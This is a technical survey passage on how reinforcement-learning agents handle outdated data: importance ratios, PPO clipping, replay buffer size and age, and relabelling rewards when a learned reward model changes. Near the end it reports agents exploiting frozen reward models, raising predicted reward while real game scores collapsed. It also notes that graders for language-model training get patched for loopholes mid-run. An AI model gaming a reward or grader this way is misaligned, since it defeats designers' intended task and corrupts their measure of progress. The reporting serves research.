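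Espeholt and colleagues tried limits of 1, 10 and 100 for ρ̄, and 1 worked best, so in their tests the lower variance helped more than the added bias hurt. They then compared V-trace against no correction on five tasks in a 3D game environment. In the runs with replay, half of each training batch came from a buffer. Each score is the average of the best three of 24 hyperparameter settings.

| Task | No correction | No correction, with replay | V-trace | V-trace, with replay |
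|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water maze | 40.3 | 35.0 | 46.8 | 47.1 |
| Keys and doors | 29.1 | 21.1 | 32.9 | 35.8 |
| Laser tag | 5.0 | 2.8 | 31.3 | 34.5 |
| Exploring for goals | 94.9 | 85.0 | 229.2 | 250.8 |
| Collecting fruit | 16.1 | 11.2 | 43.8 | 46.9 |

Replay raised the agent's scores on all five tasks with V-trace and lowered them on all five without any correction. Even without replay, the short delay between playing and learning made the uncorrected agent play laser tag very badly. A simpler method applied one truncated ratio per step to the policy update and left the value estimates uncorrected. It did about as well as V-trace when neither used replay, but scored lower on four of the five tasks when both did. Developers of language models later adopted truncated ratios too.

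### PPO: removing the reward for moving too far

PPO limits how much the policy can gain from moving away from the one that collected the data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from the product ρA, where A is the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Maximising this product makes good actions likelier, but after several passes over the same batch the changes can become destructively large. For each sample, PPO maximises instead

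min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Every ratio starts at 1 because the data are fresh, then moves as the policy changes. For a good action, the objective rises until the ratio reaches 1.2 and is flat after that, so the sample no longer raises the action's probability. For a bad action, the objective becomes flat once the ratio falls below 0.8.

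The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If a good action's ratio has dropped to 0.5, the unclipped value, 0.5A, is lower than the clipped one, 0.8A, so the sample still pushes the action's probability back up. Taking the minimum also means that the clipped objective is never higher than the unclipped one, and it favours policies close to the one that collected the batch. It does not guarantee that the policy stays close, because updates from other samples can still move a ratio out of range.

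On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues scaled scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no limit, the average was −0.39, because on one task the trained policy was much worse than random. The main alternative, penalising the difference between the old and new policies, averaged at most 0.74.

### Right actions, wrong states

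All three methods use the ratio of the action at each step, which corrects the mix of actions within a state but not how often the state appears. Suppose every corridor episode starts in cell 2, and the first move leads to cell 1 half the time under the old policy but 5% of the time under the current one. Cell 1 is then ten times too common after the first move, and weighting the actions taken there does not change that. A full correction would need the ratio of the move that led to cell 1, and in a longer task it would need the product of all the earlier ratios, which these methods were designed to avoid.

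A lookup table can tolerate this, but a neural network may not, because even for linear approximators, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's convergence guarantee depends on how often each state appears in the data. Their two-state example has no choice of action, so every importance ratio is 1 and the correction has no effect. If the learner replays only the first transition, the weight still diverges.

### How much staleness PPO can tolerate

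OpenAI used PPO to train OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the machines playing the game at first sent their data only after a full game, which could take two hours. By then the policy was thousands of gradient steps ahead, and updates based on the data were often useless or harmful.

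The team then ran controlled tests with an eighth of the batch size of a later full-scale run, each covering about a week of early training. They published new parameters every 32 gradient steps and measured staleness in published versions. To make data staler, they held it in a queue before sending it to the learner. A lag of about eight versions, or some 256 gradient steps, slowed learning significantly, although it was only a few minutes of a run lasting months. The final system sent data about once a minute and aimed for a lag of at most one version.

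A second set of tests measured the effect of *sample reuse*, the average number of times the learner trains on each sample. To raise it, the team cut the number of machines playing the game and kept the learner training at the same rate. Using each sample two or three times could double the number of updates needed to reach the same skill. At a reuse of 2, each update also gets half as much new data, so the agent needs roughly as many games as before and gains little from using each sample a second time.

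With an eighth of the machines, the measured reuse was 6.3 and the agent stalled at a skill rating below 75, while the baseline passed 150. On this scale, an agent rated about 8 points higher than its opponent wins 80% of games. Training with reuse below 1, which leaves some data unused, did slightly better than the baseline.

These tests have two weaknesses. Fewer machines also meant fewer simultaneous games, so the data became less varied as well as more heavily reused. The team had only enough resources to repeat the baseline, whose four runs differed by about 2 points. The largest effects are far bigger than that, but the tests provide little evidence about late training.

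A small lag was worthwhile. Berner and colleagues compared their normal system with one that waited for completely fresh data and used each sample at most once. The two learned about equally well per update, but the normal system reached a rating of 150 nearly three times as fast in real time. They suggested that methods designed for off-policy data might tolerate more staleness, but did not test any.

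### When the stored memory is out of date

An agent that cannot see everything at once often uses a *recurrent* network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next. To train on a sequence from the middle of an episode, the learner has to give the network some initial memory. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski and colleagues, 2019) studied how to choose that memory and introduced R2D2, a Q-learning agent that learns from experience collected by many machines.

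Starting from an empty memory is simple, but the network then treats each sequence as though nothing had happened before it. Storing the memory along with the transitions is better, but an older version of the network produced that memory. As Sherwin Chen explains in a summary of the work, the current network could have produced quite a different one from the same history. The problem resembles storing an old Q-learning target instead of recalculating it. An importance ratio cannot correct it, because the ratio adjusts for how often the old policy chose an action, and the fault here is in the network's input.

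The remedy is a *burn-in*, in which the learner runs the current network over the first part of the stored sequence without training on it, so that the memory partly recovers, and then trains on the rest. Vitalab (2020), a research group that reviewed the paper, notes that an empty starting memory distorted the network's outputs most, especially early in the sequence. Storing the memory worked better overall. Burn-in reduced the errors in Q-values only slightly but improved the final reward. The finished agent quadrupled the previous best result on 57 Atari games and exceeded human performance on 52 of them.

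### What clipping throws away

Clipping works differently when the data are old. PPO's ratios start at 1 only if the current policy has just collected the batch. With replayed data, many ratios are outside the clipping range before the first update, so some samples have no influence.

In *GIPO*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this *utilization collapse* and illustrate it with a four-cell grid. The behaviour policy moves at random, while the current policy is 1.46 times as likely to go down or right and 0.54 times as likely to go up or left. Both ratios lie outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, and PPO's gradient vanishes. The current policy could still improve, but it has already moved further from the behaviour policy than PPO allows.

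Their method, GIPO, multiplies each importance ratio by a smooth weight instead of clipping it:

ω = exp[ −½ (log ρ / σ)² ]

The weight is 1 when the policies agree and falls by the same amount for a ratio of 2 as for a ratio of ½. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. With σ = 1, a ratio of 2 gets a weight of 0.79, so the sample enters the update with a multiplier of 2 × 0.79 = 1.57. Under PPO, a good action with that ratio would contribute nothing. A ratio of 100 gets a multiplier of 0.0025, and the multiplier never exceeds 1.65. This limit introduces some bias, which a larger σ reduces at the expense of higher variance.

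Lu and colleagues tested this on simulated robot-arm tasks with a buffer of 50,000 samples. To make the data old, they cut the number of machines collecting it from 16 to 2. Late in training, 88% of the samples came from policies at least 10,000 versions old, compared with none in the fresh setting. Across ten tasks with five runs each, GIPO with σ = 1 scored 0.730 on a normalised scale, SAPO, another smooth alternative to clipping, scored 0.412, and PPO 0.180. With fresh data, the differences were smaller and the order changed on some tasks.

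An analysis of a door-opening task suggests why. PPO left more samples with almost no influence on the policy than the smooth methods did. Removing the limit did not help either, because a few samples with extreme ratios then dominated the update. The effective sample size of the old data, calculated from each sample's influence on the update, fell almost to zero, and the agent performed poorly.

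The best σ depends on the task. On ten other simulated control tasks, σ = 0.5 did best overall. On one of them, a four-legged robot, the average return was 977 with σ = 0.2 and 20 with σ = 1. The comparison puts PPO at somewhat of a disadvantage, since PPO was designed for fresh data, and it leaves out Q-learning methods designed for replay. Like other recent objectives for very old samples, GIPO averages over the states that the old policy visited. Its theoretical guarantee weakens as the data age, because it subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the old and current policies.

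## From 2015: how large a replay buffer should be and how old its contents

Importance ratios and clipping deal with old data after the learner has sampled it from the buffer. Designers can also change which transitions the buffer keeps and which ones the learner samples. DQN sampled uniformly. It made one update on 32 transitions for every four new transitions it collected, so it replayed each transition eight times on average.

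*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) found that DQN never replayed some transitions before they left the buffer, and replayed many others for the first time only long after collecting them. It also found that uniform sampling favoured data from policies that had since been updated hundreds of thousands of times.

### Replaying surprising transitions more often

Their method gives each transition a priority p, usually the size of its temporal-difference error plus a small constant. The learner then draws transition i with probability

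P(i) = pᵢᵅ / Σₖ pₖᵅ

The exponent α sets how strongly sampling favors high-error transitions, and α = 0 gives uniform sampling. With α = 0.6, a transition with ten times the error of another is about four times as likely to be sampled. New transitions enter with the highest priority in the buffer.

Changing the proportions of the data can change the values a learner converges to, as the two-state example of the deadly triad showed. Schaul and colleagues therefore multiply each update by (1 / (N · P(i)))ᵝ, where N is the number of transitions in the buffer. With β = 1, a transition that is sampled four times as often moves the estimates a quarter as far each time. They start β at 0.4 and raise it to 1 by the end of training, because they expect a small bias to matter little while the policy and the targets are still changing.

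This method raised the median score of Double DQN across 57 Atari games from 111% to 128%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%. A variant that uses the rank of each error instead of its size raised plain DQN's median across 49 games from 48% to 106%.

### Priorities that go out of date

Stored priorities also become outdated. Recalculating the errors of a million transitions after every update would take too much computation, so the learner updates a transition's priority only when it replays that transition. In the corridor, the move from cell 2 down to cell 3 has no error while all the estimates are zero, so its priority drops to almost zero. When the estimate for cell 3 rises to 1, the error becomes 0.9, but the stored priority does not change. Schaul and colleagues suggested a "staleness bonus" that would gradually raise the priority of transitions the learner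 had not replayed for a while.

Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*, tested how much outdated priorities matter. On Mountain Car, a simple control task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, an agent that kept every priority up to date learned significantly better. They used a tiny network, with two layers of 16 units, because each update to a network that small changes the values of many other states.

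Panahi, Patterson and colleagues got a less encouraging result in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (2024). Their main test was a chain of 50 states with a reward only at the far end, where prioritisation ought to help most because value has to spread back along the whole chain. Prioritisation helped when the learner only had to evaluate a fixed policy, especially with a lookup table. Recalculating the priorities every 10 or 1,000 steps added little benefit with a table and none with a neural network.

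When the agent had to learn a policy, no prioritised variant consistently beat uniform replay, either on the chain or on four other small control tasks with 100 runs each. The tasks included Mountain Car, and one variant recalculated its priorities every ten steps. The network there had two layers of 64 units, which may be why fresh priorities mattered less than they did for Pan and colleagues. Panahi and colleagues think that the simplest form of prioritisation replays the rewarded transition so often that the network also raises the values of nearby states, which creates new errors that attract more sampling.

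These tasks are much smaller than Atari games, so results on them don't overturn those from 2015, but Panahi and colleagues also describe the findings of follow-up studies as mixed. Researchers are still working on the idea. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, lowers the priority of experiences as they age when training language models.

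### Both small and large buffers can hurt

Zhang and Sutton questioned the default buffer of a million transitions. They tested buffer sizes from 100 to a million on a grid maze, a simulated moon landing and the Atari game Pong, drawing ten transitions per step.

In the maze with a lookup table, the smallest buffer worked best. Learning slowed as the buffer grew to 100,000 and recovered somewhat at a million, which the runs were too short to fill. With a neural network, a buffer of 100 failed completely, apparently because the network overfitted recent transitions and forgot earlier ones. A buffer of 10,000 learned quickly, while buffers of 100,000 or more never found the best route. In the moon landing task, a buffer of 1,000 did best and the two largest failed to solve it.

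Part of the problem is delay. If a learner draws one transition per step from a full buffer of m transitions, the chance that it replays a new transition within the next k steps is

1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ

For k = 100, this is 63% with a buffer of 100, 1% with a buffer of 10,000 and 0.01% with a buffer of a million. If the new transition is an important discovery, the agent keeps behaving as if it had not happened.

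Their remedy, *combined experience replay*, makes each batch from nine transitions drawn from the buffer plus the latest one. In the maze, this made the table learner almost insensitive to buffer size and greatly sped up the network's learning with large buffers. It also helped in the moon landing task but did little in Pong. Nine-tenths of each batch still came from the same large buffer, so much of the harm in the first two tasks must have come from using new data too late rather than from using old data.

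### Separating size from age

A larger buffer holds more data, but it also holds older data. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, tried to separate the two. They distinguished the buffer's *capacity*, the age of its oldest policy (the number of gradient updates since the oldest transition entered) and the replay ratio. In a full buffer, these are linked:

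age of oldest policy = capacity × replay ratio

If a replay buffer holds a million transitions and the agent makes one update every four steps (a replay ratio of 0.25), the oldest policy with data in the buffer is 1,000,000 × 0.25 = 250,000 updates old. Doubling the capacity at the same replay ratio doubles that age. To change only the capacity or only the age, the experimenter has to change the replay ratio.

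Fedus and colleagues did this with Rainbow, a version of DQN with several improvements, including prioritised replay. They used 14 Atari games, with three runs per game. Each entry below is the median change in score from the standard settings, whose entry is 0%. They left out two combinations because these would have needed too much play.

| Age of oldest policy (updates) | Capacity 100,000 | 316,000 | 1 million | 3.16 million | 10 million |
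|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | −75% | −77% | −77% | −72% | −55% |
| 2.5 million | −78% | −74% | −57% | −17% | +29% |
| 250,000 | −70% | −57% | 0% | +13% | +18% |
| 25,000 | −32% | +12% | +17% | not run | not run |

Scores generally rise from left to right and from top to bottom, so Fedus and colleagues concluded that more capacity and younger data both help. The main exception is in the last column, where reducing the age from 2.5 million to 250,000 lowered the gain from 29% to 18%. Two games with very rare rewards, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, caused this drop. Agents that trained only on data from recent policies did not seem to find those rewards.

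The table's evidence that age itself does harm is weaker than it appears. Every agent made the same number of gradient updates, so an agent with a lower replay ratio also collected more data. The replay ratio falls from 250 at the top of the first column to 0.25 at the bottom, so the agent with the youngest data collected a thousand times as much as the agent with the oldest.

Entries with the same replay ratio, which lie on the grid's diagonals, allow a fairer comparison. At the standard ratio of 0.25, the change was −32% with a capacity of 100,000, 0% with a million and +29% with ten million, even though each tenfold increase in capacity also made the oldest data ten times older. Seven replay ratios appear more than once in the grid, and the larger buffer scored higher at all seven despite its older contents, though some differences are tiny. For Rainbow, the benefit of more varied data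 therefore outweighed any harm from age over this range.

### Why multi-step returns mattered

Plain DQN, by contrast, barely changed. Raising its buffer's capacity from one million to ten million changed its score by +0.1% at a fixed replay ratio and by −0.4% at a fixed age. To find out why, Fedus and colleagues added four of Rainbow's components to DQN one at a time, and also removed them from Rainbow one at a time, on 20 games. Only *n-step returns* made the difference. DQN gained from a larger buffer when it had them, and Rainbow stopped gaining without them. Prioritised replay had no significant effect on the gain from a larger buffer, although one might expect it to help a learner search a larger memory.

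An n-step return adds up n recorded rewards before bootstrapping:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max Q(sₙ, a)

Rainbow uses n = 3 and does not correct for the policy that chose the later actions, so the target is biased on old data. In the corridor, suppose all the estimates are correct and the buffer holds an old sequence in which the agent went down from cell 1 to cell 2 and then back up. The one-step target for the first move is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is right. The two-step target is 0.9² × 0.81 = 0.66, which is too low for a good first move because the old policy's second move was a mistake.

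The theory shows that this bias exists, but not that it is larger than the errors it replaces. A three-step target relies less on estimates that may be badly wrong, and it depends on only two further actions chosen by the old policy. To test an extreme case, Fedus and colleagues trained agents entirely on the 200 million frames that another DQN had recorded. Multi-step returns still improved performance.

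This does not explain why multi-step returns make a *larger* buffer useful. Fedus and colleagues tested two explanations:

- **Stability.** The estimate in an n-step target counts for γⁿ instead of γ, which should make divergence less likely. But when they gave one-step DQN the same smaller factor, it still gained nothing from a larger buffer.
- **Noise.** Multi-step returns vary more, and a larger buffer might smooth out sudden changes in the data. If so, a less random game should reduce the gain. They switched off a setting that makes the game occasionally repeat the previous action, and the gain shrank, more so for larger n. It did not disappear, so noise is only part of the explanation.

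They did not test corrected multi-step methods such as Retrace.

### A bound with a staleness penalty

*On the Convergence of Experience Replay in Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Xie and Feng, 2021) analyzes the question mathematically for policy-gradient methods instead of Q-learning. The learner keeps the data from its last B policies and weights each sample by the importance ratio of its action. Its learning rate shrinks in proportion to k⁻ʳ, where k is the iteration number and r is a constant between 0 and 1.

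They bounded the average squared gradient of the expected return over K iterations. (When the gradient is zero, no tiny change to the policy would improve it, although a much better policy may exist elsewhere.) The bound is a sum of several terms, including a staleness penalty proportional to

(B + t) / Kʳ

where t is a time lag that the proof uses to let the environment "forget" its earlier states. The penalty arises because the ratios correct for the old policy's actions but not for the states it visited. Each update can move the policy only by an amount proportional to the learning rate, so the mismatch is limited by the sum of the learning rates since the sample was fresh.

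With r = 0.5 and K = 10,000, for example, Kʳ is 100. Ignoring t and the constants, keeping 10 policies adds 0.1 to the bound and keeping 1,000 adds 10. This penalty shrinks towards zero over a long run if B stays fixed or grows more slowly than Kʳ. A larger buffer can also make the gradient less noisy if the estimates from different old policies are not too strongly correlated. *Policy as Data* describes the same trade-off for a different algorithm, where a short window makes the estimates noisier and a long one biases them towards older policies.

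The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that the policy changes smoothly with its parameters, and that under any fixed policy the agent quickly settles into the same long-run pattern of states wherever it starts. It also assumes that the reward function and the environment never change. Since the result is an upper bound, the actual harm may be much smaller.

Staleness is not an issue when the policy never changes. Lim and Lee (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Experience Replay*, studied learning a fixed policy's values in a lookup table from data generated by that policy. In this setting, a larger buffer helps control the error from a constant learning rate.

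### Harm from repetition

Raising the replay ratio makes the buffer's contents older, measured in updates, but also trains the learner on each transition more often. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that their algorithm scored lower on 11 Atari games with one update every four steps than with one every eight. They suggest both effects as causes, but their test cannot separate the two. Double DQN did not benefit from the lower ratio.

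Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of repeated training on the same data. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with soft actor-critic, a common off-policy method for continuous control. In one experiment, the agent collected just 100 transitions, trained on them 100,000 times and then resumed normal training. It still had not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

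In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. A new agent with the same settings but a freshly initialised network then started with the first agent's buffer, and it quickly approached the best possible performance. The data were good enough to learn from, so repeated training must have harmed the first agent's network.

Their remedy is to reinitialise some or all of the network periodically while keeping the buffer. Across a set of simulated control tasks, resets raised soft actor-critic's average score over the middle half of runs from 501 to 656. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Periodically emptying the buffer instead was very harmful, which suggests that old data was not the problem.

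Nikishin and colleagues attributed the damage to overfitting early experience. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on another task with 1,000 transitions and up to 100,000 updates, and found a different cause. The estimated values of those transitions rose far beyond anything plausible, whereas an overfitted network should at least be accurate on the data it has seen. Agents could sometimes recover, but they first had to unlearn the inflated values, which took many new samples.

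The inflation probably starts with extrapolation error on actions missing from the data, and the optimiser's momentum then amplifies it. When Hussing and colleagues pushed the agent's policy towards recorded actions, the values inflated much less. In ordinary training with 32 updates per step, values diverged at arbitrary times, not only early on.

Rescaling the features that feed the network's last layer to a length of 1 largely fixed the problem. With this change and 8 updates per step, an agent did about as well as one with resets and 32 updates per step. High replay ratios are therefore less risky than they once were. According to *R2R2* (2026), standard off-policy methods typically made at most one update per step, while recent ones tend to use about 20, aided by ensembles of value networks or various kinds of normalisation.

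### When age is a poor guide

In all of these experiments, the rules of the environment stayed the same. Yang and colleagues changed them partway through training by weakening a walking robot's actuators. To tell which transitions were outdated, they labelled each one with the actuator strength at the time of collection and counted it as outdated whenever that differed from the current strength.

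The more often the strength alternated, the less a transition's age indicated whether it was outdated. The probability that an outdated transition was older than a valid one fell from 1.00 to 0.53. Keeping only the newest 10,000 transitions raised average return by 146 when this probability was 1.00, but lowered it by 19 at 0.87 and by 287 at 0.53.

The size of the change matters as well. In their simple model of one unknown quantity, discarding old data pays only if the old observations are off by more than

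D* = σ √[ (1/w − 1/N) / (ρ² − ρ_w²) ]

Here N is the number of observations in the full buffer, w is the number in the recent window, and ρ and ρ_w are the fractions of each that are outdated. In the earlier example of 900 old observations and 100 fresh ones, the threshold is about 0.105 if the window holds only the fresh ones. If half of the window is outdated, the threshold rises to about 0.127, and if the window is as outdated as the buffer, discarding is never worthwhile. In the robot experiments, discarding lowered the return by 154 after a permanent 40% loss of strength and raised it by 68 after a 50% loss.

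Yang and colleagues also checked that the benefit came from recency and not just from using a smaller buffer. After the 50% loss, the full buffer gave an average return of 220. The newest 10,000 transitions gave 288, while 10,000 chosen at random from the whole history gave 128. Emptying the buffer once, at the moment of the change, gave 425. But when the strength alternated, emptying it once lowered the return from 487 to 312.

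Discarding old data helped less consistently than it hurt. With a second learning algorithm, it made almost no difference after permanent damage to an actuator (+8, with a standard error of 15), but it still lowered performance by 123 under alternation.

A real robot would not have these labels. Yang and colleagues therefore estimated changes in actuator strength from how the joints responded to the robot's actions, and used the estimates to decide whether to discard old data. When they applied this rule to 24 completed training runs, it gave the better choice in 19. It detected the permanent 50% loss within one episode in all five runs, but correctly indicated that the old data should be discarded in only three. Language-model researchers face a similar choice. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) selects old samples by how much the policy has changed since they were collected, because age alone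 does not determine which are still usable.

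## From 2017: stored rewards after the reward function changes

When a robot's actuators weaken, its old records contain the wrong next states, and only new experience can replace them. An outdated reward is easier to correct, because a program can often recompute it from the rest of the record. Recomputing rewards became routinely necessary once researchers began using reward functions that are learned during training.

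### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents without giving them the task's true reward. People watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network called a *reward model* then learned to assign rewards that would explain these choices. If the rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that a person prefers the first clip is

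exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

If the sums are 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained from 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward.

The reward model kept learning from people while the agent trained, so the reward for a given move could change from one hour to the next. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods because these had worked with changing rewards before. Their two algorithms, A2C for Atari games and TRPO for robots, are on-policy, meaning they learn from fresh experience and then discard it, so rewards from an old reward model soon disappear. TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy, which normally keeps the agent trying different actions. This may not be enough when the reward changes, so they adjusted a bonus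 for random behaviour.

### Recomputing old rewards

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) instead used a version of DQN with a buffer of a million transitions. To avoid outdated rewards, they stored none in the buffer and had the current reward model compute them whenever the learner drew a batch.

The reward model changed every 100,000 agent steps, so a full buffer spanned about ten versions of it. If each transition had kept its original label, the share of labels from the current model would have risen from 0 to 10% between changes, so on average 95% of the labels would have been out of date. Late in training, though, successive models may have differed only slightly.

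Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, stored the labels but replaced all of them whenever the reward model changed. In their simulated walking and running tasks, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without a task reward. It earns a temporary reward for reaching states unlike those already in the buffer.
2. A teacher compares pairs of 50-step clips, and the reward model trains on all the comparisons so far.
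3. The program recomputes every reward in the buffer with the new model.
4. The agent collects new transitions, labels them with the current model, and trains on random batches from the buffer using soft actor-critic.
5. After 20,000 steps, the process returns to step 2.

The third step also makes the initial exploration useful for the task by replacing the rewards for novelty with rewards for walking or running.

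Rescoring the buffer takes less computation than computing rewards on demand if the learner reuses its data often enough. With the settings of Ibarz and colleagues, the learner draws 800,000 samples between changes of the reward model, so computing rewards on demand takes about as much computation as rescoring the full buffer once. PEBBLE uses batches of 1,024. At one update per step, it would draw about 20 million samples between changes, far more than the number of transitions it has stored, so rescoring each transition once takes much less computation.

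Lee and colleagues tested relabelling on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk. A scripted teacher answered 1,400 comparisons according to the true reward, 70 at a time, so the reward model changed about 20 times. Over ten runs, adding relabelling to the basic agent significantly improved its performance, and adding the exploration phase improved it further. Lee and colleagues present the result as learning curves and don't give a number for the size of the effect.

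This is good evidence that leaving old labels in place can do harm, but the reward model started out untrained, so its earliest labels were close to meaningless. Old labels might do much less harm after a small correction late in training. The test also compared relabelling only with leaving the labels alone, not with emptying the buffer.

*Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) provides a second test, with deliberately false original labels. Muslimani and Taylor took 50,000 transitions from a randomly acting agent and labelled them all with a reward of zero, the lowest the task allowed. These labels gave the reward model a head start, since random behaviour is usually bad. The agent's buffer also started with these transitions, which the program relabelled as the reward model improved.

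When Muslimani and Taylor instead left these labels at zero throughout training, a simulated walker performed worse. The true rewards of random behaviour were mostly close to zero, so most of the labels were nearly correct. They think the harm came from a small bias that relabelling would have reduced over time. The evidence is again a set of learning curves, here averaged over five runs on one task that used numerical ratings instead of comparisons.

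Relabelling is still in use. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained a DQN to control traffic lights at a simulated junction, with a language model making the comparisons. Their system collects new comparisons every 5,000 steps and relabels the whole buffer whenever the reward model changes. (Relabelling is separate from current-reward-function optimisation, which concerns how an agent evaluates its future plans.)

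### How long a wrong label lasts

Suppose a DQN's designers correct its reward function when the buffer is full but leave the million stored reward labels unchanged. The old labels leave the buffer steadily over the next million steps. DQN replays each transition eight times on average, so it draws 8 million samples in that time, about half of them with old labels. At the 15 agent steps per second that Ibarz and colleagues used, the last old label leaves the buffer after about 18 hours of play.

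A small error in the labels can cause a large error in the values. If every label is too high by 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the values converge to estimates that are too high by

0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99² + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

If the task never ends, an error that is the same everywhere does no harm, because it raises every action's value by the same amount. In a task that ends, it gives the agent a reason to delay the end. An uneven error is also a problem, because a region with mostly old labels can look better by up to 10 than one with mostly new labels. An agent that goes to the region with old labels will collect correctly labelled transitions there, which gradually dilute the error.

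Mixing labels from two reward models can cause this problem even if the models are equally good. Adding 0.1 to every reward raises the total for each 25-step clip in a comparison by 2.5, so the predicted choice stays the same. Comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale, and two models that predict the same choice in every comparison may give labels that differ by a constant. Ibarz and colleagues reduced this risk by rescaling the rewards to an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. On that scale, an error of 0.1 is two standard deviations.

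### What relabelling cannot repair

Relabelling corrects the rewards in the buffer but not the value estimates the agent has already learned from them. Suppose an agent in the corridor has learned the correct values for a reward of 1 at the bottom exit, and the designers then remove this reward and relabel the buffer. The next replay of the exit move lowers its value from 1 to 0, but going up from cell 3 still has a value of 0.81, because it leads to cell 2, where going down has a value of 0.9. That 0.9 now depends on the 0.81 in cell 3.

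Replaying the move down from cell 2 lowers that move's value to 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, and replaying the move up from cell 3 then lowers its value to 0.66. Each estimate is computed from the other, so each replay sets one value only a tenth below the other. A new reward at the top exit would spread much faster, because each replay could carry the reward's full discounted value one cell further.

With γ = 0.99, each round of replays removes only 1% of such an error, so halving it takes 69 rounds. A target network slows this down. Ibarz and colleagues updated theirs every 8,000 steps, and at that rate a learner with one-step targets would need about 550,000 steps to halve the error, even if it fitted every target exactly. Three-step targets, which they used alongside one-step targets, remove about 3% a round. Prioritised replay can add to the delay, because a transition's stored priority does not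 rise when a new reward model gives it a large error.

The reward model can also be wrong about the agent's current behaviour. A person's comparison of two clips may remain valid, but it provides little information about behaviour that appeared later. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all their comparisons at the start of training. On the Atari game Pong, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the true reward, so the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

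Ibarz and colleagues found a similar problem with a fully trained reward model. They took the model from their most successful run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning, and it did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where it found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. Relabelling could not have helped, because the frozen model would have given every transition the same label again.

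They found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models. When people kept comparing new clips, they could mark down an exploit once it became common, although scores sometimes dropped temporarily. The labelling rate fell during training, roughly in proportion to 5/(T + 5), where T is the number of agent steps in millions. About half of the comparisons collected after the start would therefore come from the first 12 million of 50 million steps, leaving fewer to catch exploits that appear late.

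Relabelling a buffer can restore false labels if the reward model was trained on them. Muslimani and Taylor's method failed on a simulated running task when they gave a reward of zero to transitions from a fully trained agent instead of a random one. The program still relabelled the buffer, but it used a reward model that had learned from the same false labels.

Finally, a record may lack the information needed to rescore it. Christiano and colleagues note that when an agent cannot observe everything, the reward may have to depend on the whole sequence of observations, which a buffer of separate transitions may not preserve. In the traffic experiment, the language model judged descriptions that included the carbon emitted in the last five seconds, but the controller's observations covered only the lights, traffic density and queues. If the designers later wanted to compare old clips by their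 emissions, they could not do so from those observations alone and would have to either keep the old labels or reject the records.

### When designers plan the change

Missing information is less of a problem if designers know the next reward function in advance. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, trained agents in two stages. The first rewarded only the main task, such as spinning an object or driving a robot to a goal. The second added further aims, such as using small movements or keeping to a planned path. Agents trained on the full reward from the start sometimes earned most of their reward from the added aims and never learned the main task.

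Each record stored both rewards, and the learner switched from one to the other at the start of the second stage. The learner could then keep using the old experience without recomputing its rewards.

To find out what was worth keeping when the reward function changed, the researchers tested emptying the buffer and, separately, resetting the networks. On three standard control tasks, emptying the buffer made little difference, but resetting the networks substantially reduced performance. On a harder task, in which a mobile robot had to avoid obstacles, emptying the buffer also substantially reduced performance. Each result comes from four runs.

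Keeping old networks after a change of reward is therefore not always harmful, even though some of their value estimates are wrong. The reset test also erased the policy, so it cannot show whether the old value estimates were useful in themselves. The new reward contained the old one, so most of what the agent had learned still applied. If the designers were instead removing a reward for exploiting a loophole, the old policy might be what they wanted to get rid of. No run kept using the first-stage labels in the second stage, so the study does not measure the harm from uncorrected labels.

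### Correcting a grader while a language model trains

In language-model training, a *grader* is a program or model that scores responses. Designers may find and fix a loophole in the grader partway through a run, leaving stored responses with scores from the old version.

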